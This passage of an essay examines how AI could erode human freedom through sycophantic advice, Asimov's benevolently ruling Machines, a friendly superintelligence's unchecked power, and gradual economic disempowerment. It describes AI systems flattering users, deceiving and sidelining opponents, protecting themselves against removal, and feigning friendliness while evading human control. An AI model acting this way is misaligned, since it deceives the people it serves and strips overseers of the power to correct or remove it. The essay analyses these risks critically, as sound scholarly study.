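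These trials show people failing to learn a skill, not losing one they already had. Krook's evidence on losing skills is weaker. He cites a Microsoft survey of 319 office workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, but they were judging their own effort, and they may have trusted the AI most on tasks that needed little thought.

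An earlier alarm about technology and memory is another reason for caution. In 2011 the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, as if they were thinking of looking up the answer. A team led by Colin Camerer repeated the experiment in 2018 with more participants and did not find the effect.

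Losing a skill does not necessarily make someone less free. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found in 2020 that people who relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested only 13 people three years later, but those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime had declined most. A driver whose spatial memory has declined depends more on the device, which matters if it fails or if someone can switch it off, but she still decides where to go, and her judgement about her life is intact.

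Judging what to do is the more important skill for freedom, and researchers have hardly begun to measure how AI affects it. One trial that comes close is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. People who talked to a version that tended to take their side came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the trial supports what Sharma and colleagues could only observe, that people may prefer advice that misleads them.

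It measured people's opinions after a short conversation, so it cannot show whether years of such advice would leave them unable to judge a quarrel fairly. If that ability fades with disuse, people would need to keep practising it. Since 2013, the American aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, so that they can still do it when the autopilot fails. Nobody can practise leaving a partner in the same way. To stay able to make that decision, a person would have to keep making smaller ones, such as how to answer an angry message. Many of the users in Sharma's study were handing over these smaller decisions.

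## A superintelligence that rules kindly

In Isaac Asimov's short story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), set in 2052, the whole world has handed its economic decisions to computers that act only for humanity's good. A person can ignore what an AI assistant tells her about her partner, but ignoring these computers makes no difference to what happens. Philosophers have since asked whether people could be free under a ruler that was far cleverer than they were and always kind.

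### Asimov's Machines

Four computers, which Asimov calls the Machines, each plan the economy of one region of the Earth. They are robots, so Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids them to harm people or let people come to harm. War, famine and unemployment have ended. People no longer argue over who should own the factories, because an owner can use them only as the Machines direct. People still dig canals and grow food, but they have given up the decisions, which is the reverse of what Wilde proposed.

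Then a few things go slightly wrong. A steel company makes 20,000 tons too much, a Mexican canal falls two months behind schedule, and a Spanish mercury mine produces less than it should. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, wants someone to check the Machines, but nobody can. Mathematicians designed a computer, used it to design a more complicated one, and continued for ten rounds, until no human could follow the result. Byerley asks a Machine to account for the surplus steel, and it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

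Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who resent taking orders from the Machines. He thinks its members are ignoring instructions in order to discredit the Machines, and he plans to outlaw the society and bar its members from responsible jobs. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that the plan will fail and that nothing is wrong. She explains it like this:

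1. When a manager disobeys a Machine, the Machine learns how he tends to disobey. It slants its next instructions so that, by disobeying them, he does what it wanted all along.
2. The Machines serve humanity as a whole. Losing them would do humanity great harm, so they protect themselves first.
3. They therefore ease their opponents out of influential positions, hurting each of them as little as possible.

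Rama Vrasayana, a member of the society, ran an iodine plant until a more efficient one opened in the same city. The Machine had allowed the new plant without warning him to modernise, and he now works there as an engineer on lower pay. Another member, Francisco Villafranca, was in charge of the canal when part of it caved in. He insisted that he had followed the Machine's figures, but when his colleagues ran the problem again, the Machine gave different ones. They offered him a junior post, and he resigned.

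If Calvin is right, Villafranca is in a worse position than the people who received Robodebt letters, who could sometimes find a payslip that proved the system wrong. He has only his own word. The Machines are also right about what is good for humanity, so a tribunal that asked only whether his removal did more good than harm would rule against him. Even so, he is subject to a power he cannot contest. By Raz's standard he has also lost his independence, because the Machine removed him by deceiving him.

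The Machines' aim is as vague as "Keep the city healthy", so it leaves nearly every decision to them. Calvin says only they know what the good of humanity requires. It might be a return to farming or a caste society, and the Machines would bring it about without telling people, because people would resist.

Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, since people have always been at the mercy of the climate, war and economic forces they did not understand. On Pettit's account this is a poor comparison, because the Machines, unlike a drought, behave like agents. They single people out, plan around their resistance and conceal the plan. People also had more say than Calvin allows. Unions and legislatures shortened the working week even though they did not fully understand the economy.

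Calvin admits that her explanation is a guess. The surplus steel and the late canal could result from a Machine quietly removing its opponents for everyone's good, or from a Machine starting to fail. Byerley asks how they can take the chance that she is right, and she answers only that they must.

### Butler's horses and dogs

The idea that machines might keep people as domestic animals is older than computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a half-joking letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would probably be better off tame than wild. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which grew out of the letter, is about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear of being ruled by them.

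Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, as a farmer looks after his sheep, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. That reason would no longer hold once machines could do these things for themselves, and he noted that factories were already using machines to make machines.

He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. He wrote that any objection that this was impossible would prove that people's servitude had already begun. He was probably joking about the destruction, but his test is serious because it depends on whether people can get rid of their rulers, however well those rulers treat them.

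### Why kindness is not enough

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that once computers had control, people might never get it back. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow argues that being a well-kept pet would be a disaster for human freedom.

Sparrow assumes, for the sake of argument, that researchers may create a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. People might build an AI slightly cleverer than themselves, which could build one slightly cleverer still, and so on, perhaps too fast for anyone to intervene. He says he struggles to judge how likely this is. Many people who worry about it are trying to work out how to make such a system friendly, so that it continues to care about human interests. Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded completely, people would still be unfree.

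Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would have arbitrary power over people even if it interfered only when that was good for them. He compares it to a benevolent dictator, who does the same and is still a dictator. The dictator's subjects do well only for as long as he wishes them well. Sparrow argues that people are free only if their freedom is resilient, meaning that it does not disappear as soon as someone more powerful decides it should.

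Sparrow does not think it would be enough for a superintelligence to ask people what they wanted and then do it. He says power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to reason and justify what it does in terms that citizens accept. Citizens who are not convinced must also be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it.

A superintelligence might be better than any government at giving reasons. It could explain each decision to each person in words they understood, and change its plans when someone made a good point. But people could not force it to do either. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power, which is why they put so much effort into making it friendly. If they are right, Sparrow argues, people would be safe only because the machine did not want to hurt them.

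The power to overthrow a ruler is a problem for republicans even when the ruler is human. Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) argues that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* defends republican theory against this argument. Their defence is stronger because millions of people would have to act together to use this power against one person, and a constitution can make that harder. But the danger is still real for anyone whose neighbours dislike them.

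A superintelligence could protect such a person better than any court, because her neighbours could not overthrow it. Pettit wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of state he recommends, though he may have meant only that people are weak. Either way, the protection would have a drawback on his own theory, because the disliked woman would escape her neighbours' power only by living, as they would, under the machine's.

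### A machine that could never want to harm anyone

Some researchers want a guarantee that a friendly superintelligence will never turn against people. Since nobody could restrain it from outside, it would have to start with a desire to serve human interests and never want to change that desire.

Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom, and ordinary ideas about free will, to their limits, but he still thinks people would be dominated. The machine could hurt them if it wanted to, and domination depends on what a ruler can do, whether or not the ruler wants to do it. To preserve freedom, he says, the machine would have to be unable to act against human interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to.

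He gives several reasons not to rely on such a design. A machine whose desires are fixed in this way may not be a genuine agent, and so may not be genuinely intelligent. He also doubts that anyone could impose the limit on a superintelligence. And if its designers fixed its idea of human interests and got it slightly wrong, nobody could correct the mistake.

The doubt about agency supports Sparrow's case less than the other two doubts do. Pettit holds that only agents dominate, so if the fixed machine is not an agent, it does not dominate anyone. But it may well be an agent. The philosopher Morgan Luck, who replied to Sparrow in 2024, points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. So if the design worked, people could be free under the machine whether or not it was an agent.

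The practical doubts remain, and they are serious. Whoever defined human interests for the machine would also be deciding for everyone who came later. If the designers valued safety over adventure, their great-grandchildren might find that no machine would help them climb a mountain and that they had no one to appeal to.

### The eyeball test

Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look one another in the eye. A superintelligence would probably have cameras instead of eyes, and looking into them would not reassure anyone that it regarded her as an equal, because she would not be its equal. Sparrow expects that people would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners to be fed, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. He says that many women and many employees already know what it is like to have to anticipate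 the wishes of someone with power over them.

Sparrow treats the test as showing whether people feel dominated, and assumes that they are usually right. Asimov's story casts doubt on this assumption. The cheerful official who runs the Tropic Region tells Byerley that the Machine is just a labour-saving device and that his people could do without it. He neither fears it nor wishes to please it. If Calvin is right, the official is mistaken about his position, because the Machines would deal with him as they dealt with Villafranca if he tried to do without them. Pettit's version of the test handles this case better, because it depends on whether someone has good reason to be afraid, whether or not she is.

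People would also have no reason to fear or flatter the machine if they knew it would never want to harm them. Sparrow's description therefore fits a superintelligence that is friendly for now much better than one that is guaranteed to stay friendly.

### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, asks whether being dominated by a friendly superintelligence would be so bad. He compares the stakes to flying. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Some people would be happy with the best outcome that Minsky described. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that people want to be the family pet. But if Sparrow is right, building a superintelligence is like boarding a plane that is sure to be hijacked.

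Luck reconstructs Sparrow's argument in this way:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The third premise depends on the claim that a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Luck counts interference as arbitrary when the person affected cannot control it.

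Luck then puts God in the place of the superintelligence, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Sparrow's objections to the superintelligence all seem to apply. God would interfere only for the best and might consult people first, but they could not control the interference, overthrow God if they disagreed, or look God in the eye as an equal. So if the argument works, people should not want God to exist either. Luck thinks this will trouble anyone who hopes that God exists, even if they don't believe it.

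An atheist who is glad that there is no God can accept this conclusion. A believer can avoid it, because hoping that God exists is different from building a ruler. Nobody chooses whether there is a God, but a company or government that built a superintelligence would be choosing a master for everyone else. Luck's argument concerns what people should want to exist, not what researchers should do, which is the subject of Sparrow's practical conclusion. Someone could be glad to learn that a good and powerful being had always existed and still object to her neighbours making one.

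Luck rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free, at least if "free" means as free as possible. He does not try to show that a friendly superintelligence would leave people undominated. He argues against the premise by describing two futures in which humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that make people decadent. In both, people grow afraid that other civilisations might threaten their luxury, and decide to attack first.

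- In one future, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests. Humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life.
- In the other, the superintelligence can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops the attack.

The superintelligence that stops the attack dominates humanity, yet Luck thinks the future with it is clearly better, even though that future is worse for humanity's interests as people then see them. He concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. He calls this optimal freedom, as opposed to maximal freedom. The right kind of ruler would leave people as much freedom as it could while keeping the power to intervene when it should.

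It is hard to deny that something should stop the attack, but stopping people from killing others does not always mean dominating them. On Pettit's account, police who arrest a murderer under laws that citizens control do not dominate him. Luck's example needs an uncontrolled ruler because he makes all of humanity corrupt, so any check answerable to humans would fail. He also assumes that the superintelligence judges correctly. If it had mistaken a defensive fleet for an invasion, the same power would have left people helpless, and they could not have known beforehand which case they were in. The example shows that a dominated world can be better than a free one, but not that people should expect theirs to be. Judging correctly also may not give a ruler the right to rule.

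Luck also uses the example of parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that parents inevitably dominate their children, because nobody could remove parents' power to interfere without also destroying the care and intimacy that children need. She thinks parents should therefore bring up children in the least dominating way they can. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

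He does show that, but Gheaus's standard may be harder for a superintelligence to meet than he intends. Children cannot survive without someone in charge of them, and they eventually grow up and leave. Adults could get many of the benefits of advanced machines from ones with much less power over them, such as the city's sewer robots, which its engineers can recall at any time. If the least dominating arrangement is the right one, people should not accept a ruler they cannot remove to get benefits that removable machines could provide.

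Because Luck rejects the first premise, he has to concede that people would lose freedom under a friendly superintelligence, which is what Sparrow set out to prove. His argument also requires the ruler to be the right kind of agent, and he says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become a machine's pets, if the benefits were spectacular enough. Neither thinks that freedom must always come first, but they disagree about whether losing it is a strong reason not to build the machine or only one drawback among others.

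### Whether unused power takes freedom away

Luck and Sparrow both accept Pettit's view that a power can make people unfree without ever being used. Sparrow suspects that many writers worry about whether AI will be friendly, and few about its power, because they think of freedom as negative freedom. He adds that this view suits many of these writers, whose funding comes from organisations that already have great power over their users. Even if he is right about their motives, negative freedom has defenders who give arguments for it.

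Carter and Kramer deny that the slave of a gentle master is a special case. They hold that unused power matters only because someone may use it. According to *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, they think a person's overall freedom at a given time depends partly on how probable it is, at that time, that others will interfere with her later. A slave whose master had a 50% chance of beating him was no freer than other slaves in the same position just because the beating never came.

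This lets us roughly measure a loss of freedom. Suppose a person has 100 options and a ruler could close any of them. Her expected loss is the number of options multiplied by the chance that the ruler interferes with each one. The numbers here are invented.

| Ruler | Chance of interference in each option | Expected loss | Options dominated, on Pettit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel master | 50% | 50 | 100 |
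| Moody master | 5% | 5 | 100 |
| Friendly superintelligence | 0.1% | 0.1 | 100 |
| Superintelligence that will never want to interfere | 0% | 0 | 100 |

Under the friendly superintelligence, the person can expect to lose a tenth of one option out of 100, so Carter and Kramer can say that she is almost completely free. Pettit cannot, because he counts all 100 options as dominated if the ruler could close any of them at will. He does not have to say that all four rulers are equally bad, however, because he allows domination to vary in intensity as well as extent.

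If they are right, researchers who made a superintelligence reliably friendly would also have solved most of the problem of freedom, and Sparrow would be wrong to call their work a distraction.

However, very different risks can produce the same expected loss of 0.1. If the chance of interference is independent for each option, a person has about a 10% chance of losing at least one, and will almost certainly keep the rest. If the superintelligence either stays friendly or turns against people altogether, she has a 0.1% chance of losing all 100 at once. The second risk seems closer to what people fear from a superintelligence, and someone could reasonably think it much worse.

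Pettit also objects to making freedom a matter of probability. As Goldwater explains, Carter and Kramer concede that whether a slave suffers interference is then a matter of likelihood and contingent fact. Pettit thinks a person in someone else's power is unfree by definition. So he thinks a slave remains unfree no matter how unlikely his master is to interfere, because the master still decides whether to do so.

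Pettit's argument for this resembles Berlin's complaint about the contented prisoner. Suppose the slave of the moody master learns to flatter him, and the chance of interference falls from 5% to 1%. The slave's expected loss falls from five options to one, so he seems to have won back four options by grovelling. Pettit finds this absurd, since the slave has only become better at living under a master.

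Carter and Kramer can reply that the simple sum leaves out the freedom the slave loses by having to flatter his master. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy*, a conference paper, quotes Kramer's view that a person's overall freedom depends largely on which options she can take together. The slave can now spend his evenings as he likes, but he can't do that and also say what he thinks of his master. Every combination that includes speaking his mind is closed to him, so he has gained much less than four options.

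The same answer works for Asimov's world. A member of the Society for Humanity can oppose the Machines or run a steel company, but he cannot do both for long. Nobody can get rid of the Machines either, since Calvin predicts that they would block every attempt. If we measure negative freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person, and count interference by machines as well as by people, we can count these as large losses of negative freedom without a separate idea of domination.

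In ordinary life, the two theories may seldom disagree about who is free. *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter, 2008) considers two possible reasons, that the theories describe the same thing in different words or that they describe different things that usually occur together. Human masters with unchecked power tend to use it eventually, especially against people who defy them, so it is hard to find a case where someone has such power but is unlikely to use it.

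Suppose a superintelligence were certain never to want to interfere with people, and would even let them switch it off if they asked, though it could refuse. No combination of options is closed to them, and the probability of interference is zero. Carter and Kramer would say they have lost no freedom, while on Sparrow's view they are still slaves. This republican verdict is least convincing here, because it implies that people are enslaved by a being that will do whatever they decide, since it could do otherwise if it were different.

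This helps only people who know that the probability is zero. Carter treats the relation between power and freedom as an empirical one, which social scientists could study as they study how electoral systems affect political stability. They can study electoral systems because there have been many elections, but nobody could observe a hundred superintelligences and count how many stayed friendly. A machine that was only pretending would also act like a friendly one until it no longer needed to. At the end of the story, Byerley has ten years of peace and plenty as evidence that the Machines are kind, but he cannot find out what they will do next.

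## An economy and a state that no longer need human workers

Asimov's Machines run the world as a single system that nobody can overrule. But people could also lose control without such a system, if governments and companies stopped needing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen because machines do people's work well, even if no machine tries to seize power.

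### Why institutions have served people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these institutions useful to them in two ways. They vote, strike and choose what to buy. Institutions also need people's labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative.
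3. If machines supply the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and machines may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Influence that people lose in one area makes it harder for them to keep influence in the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

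A government that neglects its schools eventually runs short of engineers and taxpayers, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to teach children to read. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the protection they get from being needed, because they have never lived without it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or housing because machines outbid them for land and energy. They think the process could even end in human extinction. That is much more speculative than the early steps, but relative disempowerment alone would threaten people's freedom.

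### How the need for people could disappear

People are both the workers and the customers in an economy. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can afford it because somebody pays for her work too. If machines took over the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

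The economy could stop needing human workers without any company intending it. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one whose machines decide faster. Unlike employees, machines can also work without rest and be copied once trained. Employers who hire people have to pay payroll taxes and obey minimum-wage and safety laws, while few similar rules apply to AI. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to buy the machines.

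Culture has also depended on people, because ideas, stories and customs survive only if people pass them on. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it therefore tends to die out with them. This has limited the damage from harmful beliefs, though it has never stopped them from spreading. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and increasingly wrote for one another, a belief could keep spreading however much it harmed the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the position people could end up in to that of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing while the states they live in marginalize them.

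States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check. AI could also draft and interpret laws, perhaps making them so complicated that citizens could not understand their rights without a machine's help. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and what existing ones meant.

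These institutions could correct one another, for example if the state taxed AI companies and supported people who had lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can work in either direction. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. Even if the state did support people who had lost their wages, it would gain economic influence over them as they lost theirs over it.

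### What a general strike would cost

Suppose a country's government collects 100 million crowns a month, 60 million of it from taxes on people's work. The rest comes mostly from taxes on companies, which need workers to make a profit. If everyone stopped work for a month, the government would lose the 60 million and another 30 million in company taxes.

A generation later, machines do nearly all the work, and they keep running during a strike. The government still collects 100 million crowns a month, but only 5 million of that comes from people's work. Most people now live on a basic income, which costs the government 50 million a month.

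| Millions of crowns a month | Labour provides 60% of revenue | Labour provides 5% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost from labour | 60 | 5 |
| Other revenue lost | 30 | 0 |
| Total lost in the strike | 90 | 5 |
| Saved if the government stops paying strikers | 0 | 50 |
| Effect on the government's budget | −90 | +45 |

The first strike costs the government almost all its revenue and stops trains, hospitals and power stations, so the government has to negotiate within days. The second strike costs it 5% of revenue, and if it cuts off the strikers' basic income, it ends the month 45 million better off. A boycott would not help the strikers much either, since most of the money they could refuse to spend comes from the government.

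People who hand over a task to machines seem to keep the decisions about it, as the city engineers do with their sewer robots. But the sewer cleaners had some influence over the city because it would have begun to smell if they stopped work, and they lose that influence when robots replace them. If the same thing happens in every occupation, most people could lose their influence over public decisions, even though each machine only carries out tasks that somebody has set.

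The people in the second strike may have more real freedom than their grandparents did. They have an income and all their time, and nobody makes them go down a mine. But if the government can stop their income whenever it likes, they are subject to arbitrary power, and they can no longer resist it by refusing to work. Wilde wanted to free people from work they had to do to survive, but because others needed that work, people could also resist by refusing to do it.

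The example assumes that the government is willing to punish strikers and that no court or election would stop it. Historical evidence can help show whether courts and elections still protect people when a state does not need their work.

### Evidence from oil-funded states

Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it gets much of its money from outside sources, such as oil sales, rather than from taxing its own people. Oil fields need few workers, so these states are the closest existing comparison to a state funded by machines' output. The Gulf states are examples, and their citizens could do little when their governments cut subsidies.

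Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the comparison with data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He accounted for income, religion, earlier type of government and membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy than it otherwise would have. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people, had no such effect.

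The farm result fits the idea that governments respond to people whose work they need, but it does not show that labour is the reason, because farm exports also bring less money directly to the government. A later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), reports that oil and gas are the only resources that researchers consistently link to less democracy. Mines also employ relatively few people for the value they produce, so they should have a similar effect if the need for workers were the whole explanation.

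Taxation may matter more than labour. When a government with plenty of oil money lowers taxes, its citizens may have less reason to ask how it spends the money. In an experiment Ross describes, involving 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more closely, while a "windfall" treatment did not. But the political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes in the earlier article, found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had led people to demand democracy. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but the revolts did not become movements for representative government.

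Other researchers doubt that oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that a country's history may explain both its dependence on oil and its lack of democracy. They studied what happened within each country as its resource income changed between 1800 and 2006, and found no general tendency for resources to block democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in the developing world took over the oil industry from foreign companies that had kept most of the profits. If they are right, the effect of oil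 income on democracy depends on who receives it. A government that collected most of the income from AI might therefore depend less on its citizens. If it left that income with a few companies, it might come to depend on them instead.

The evidence for oil's political effects is stronger in dictatorships than in democracies. Ross's review concludes that oil helps existing dictatorships survive, and a statistical summary of 29 studies supports a link between oil and less democracy. But studies disagree about whether oil weakens democracies, and some find that it makes them more stable. In his 2001 article, Ross notes that large oil discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

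Norway is therefore a reason to hope that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state gets its money. But it is only a partial test, because its fuel exports were worth about 13% of its national output in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and it still needed its people to work and pay taxes. No country has yet kept its democracy after its people's work became almost worthless to the state.

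### Whether rulers gave way because they needed people

Kulveit and colleagues also rely on the broader historical claim that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Their examples include South Korea and Taiwan, where they think dictatorships' investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later.

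*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) compares every transition to democracy since 1800 with theories in which rulers choose to share power, for example to avoid a revolution or to persuade citizens to fight a war. These theories fit at most about a third of the cases. In more than two thirds, the evidence suggests that rulers made mistakes while trying to prevent democracy.

Treisman's finding counts against the idea that rulers calculated how much they needed their people and granted rights to match. But it doesn't show that people's usefulness was irrelevant. A ruler who provokes a protest by mistake is in more danger if the protesters can shut down the ports or if the army won't fire on them. He might survive the same mistake if the ports and the army were automated. The finding could make automation more worrying, because people who gained democracy through a ruler's error might need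 a much larger error next time.

### Whether property and votes could replace labour

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, argues that Kulveit and colleagues move too quickly from people losing their wages to people losing their economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to their human owners, who can have other AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, competition among them may keep those wages low, and governments can tax them. People who own nearly everything can also decide what culture they pay for, even if machines create it.

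Kulveit and colleagues note that England's landowning aristocrats started the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost power to entrepreneurs who owned newer kinds of capital. Owning part of today's economy may not give someone a large share of the next one. Culture also shapes what people want, so the owners' spending would not be a completely independent check on what the machines produced.

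The critic expects only a small fraction of people to own much capital, and accepts that this could severely concentrate power. So the objection supports only the claim that some humans would stay in control, not that most would. For the former sewer cleaner, being at the mercy of a few owners is hardly better than being at the mercy of a system that nobody controls. On Pettit's account, the owners' power is more clearly domination, because they are agents. But a system that nobody controls would still reduce people's positive freedom by taking away their share in collective decisions.

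In a comment on the forum post where Kulveit (2025) shared the paper, Matthew Barnett questions whether losing power would be so bad, since most people do not regret the aristocracy's loss of influence. That is a fair warning against assuming that every group should keep the power it has. But the aristocrats lost their outsized share of power to other people, and they could still vote, work and go to court. Barnett's comparison is more reassuring if people would keep similar protections after machines replaced them, but whether they would is in dispute.

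People do not need a job to vote, which is probably the best reason to think they could keep some power without labour. Retired people have a great deal of political influence in many democracies. A vote can also decide who runs the government even though it does not reduce the government's revenue. In the invented country, an election after the second strike could remove the ministers who stopped the payments.

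The protection lasts only if the government has to hold elections and leave office when it loses. Today, officials, soldiers and workers can refuse to cooperate with a government that ignores the result. Retired people benefit from this too, although others do the refusing. Laws and court rulings would still matter in an automated state, but someone or something would have to enforce them, and a government that controlled the machines could order the machines not to.

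### Whether AI could help people keep control

AI might also strengthen citizens. The critic suggests that everyone could have an AI system to represent their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar. Such a system could read a 2,000-page budget, find the paragraph that cuts someone's pension, and help them organise with others who would lose money. Many people cannot do this now because they lack the time or knowledge.

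But an assistant can explain someone's interests to her without giving her the power to defend them. The people in the second strike could understand the government's finances perfectly and still have nothing to withhold. They would also depend on the company that supplied the assistant.

The critic's strongest argument assumes that AI systems are "aligned", meaning roughly that they do what people want. A president or chief executive with a truthful and very capable AI assistant would then learn from it that current policies were leading to disaster. Only a few states and companies lead AI development, so their leaders should be able to agree to stop. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

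That figure is a guess, but the argument points to a weakness in the case. Kulveit and colleagues describe in detail why companies and states would compete, but say less about why the few people in charge would let the competition destroy their own power. One possible answer is that even leaders who see the danger cannot avoid it unless the others cooperate, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Another is that an AI system may faithfully serve a ministry or company, whose interests can differ from those of the people who work there or nominally run it.

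People may also choose not to hear the warning. In the critic's attempt at the most convincing version of the scenario, most people prefer AI systems that play down the danger and flatter them. This is more plausible given that, in the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, users tended to give higher ratings to those with more potential to disempower them. The conversations also suggest a link between individual deference and the wider economy. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but the people on those teams stop applying their own values, less of the economy's important work will reflect anyone's values.

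The critic also argues that because the process is gradual, people can respond to problems as they appear, with better information and better AI. This is sensible for problems that don't get harder to fix. But in the invented country, people lose bargaining power as machines take over the work. When labour provides 60% of revenue, a strike can force the government to change course. By the time it provides 5%, people will have much less power to fix the problem, even though they will see it much more clearly.

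### Sharing the machines and their income

The simplest way to share the gains is to tax them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates to the public. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, both to support people and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try to avoid them and countries that adopt them may fall behind.

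The timing of such a tax may matter as much as the rate. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, argues that governments need to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. A government has reasons to agree to a generous scheme while it still needs workers' votes, taxes and cooperation. Once it no longer needs them, it might have fewer reasons to create a scheme, and perhaps fewer to keep an existing one.

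European governments may need new taxes even if AI makes their countries richer. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which automation moves income from labour to capital, such as machines and company shares, which EU countries tax more lightly. In the model, tax revenue grows, but more slowly than output. If people want more public services as they get richer, governments remain short of money.

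A tax with rebates gives people an income, but the government still decides how much they get. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies could make people less dependent on the government. If the invented country's citizens owned the machines in equal shares and received the profits directly, and the government had to tax those dividends, it would again get most of its money from its people. The Indonesian experiment gives some reason to think they would watch the government's spending more closely than if it collected the profits itself and sent them an allowance.

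Shares would not automatically replace the power to strike, however. The government could collect the tax from the companies before shareholders received any money, so citizens could not easily refuse to pay. Some people would sell their shares in a bad year, and after a few decades most of the machines might belong to a small group again. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also stop people from selling shares for other reasons, such as to start a business.

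Shareholders' power to make decisions matters more than how much money they receive. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers giving people economic leverage similar to workers' power to withhold their labour. An ordinary dividend does not provide that leverage, but citizens would come closer to having it if their shares carried votes and a majority could make the companies stop supplying a government that had cancelled an election. Even then, the machines would have to obey the shareholders rather than the ministers, and a minority would need protection from the majority.

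### The economy in late 2026

In late 2026, employers and governments still needed human workers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at about 60%, as it had been for over a century. Chatbots had not measurably changed Danish workers' hours, and Amazon still employed many people alongside its robots.

Some of this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and AI systems have become much more capable since, so it is a weak guide to how quickly the need for workers could fall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. Even if it does, people could keep jobs that others want a human to do, such as nursing or teaching.

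Labour's share of output is an incomplete measure of people's influence. A company could employ as many people as before but let AI make all its important decisions. Its workers could still strike, but no person would be running the company. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

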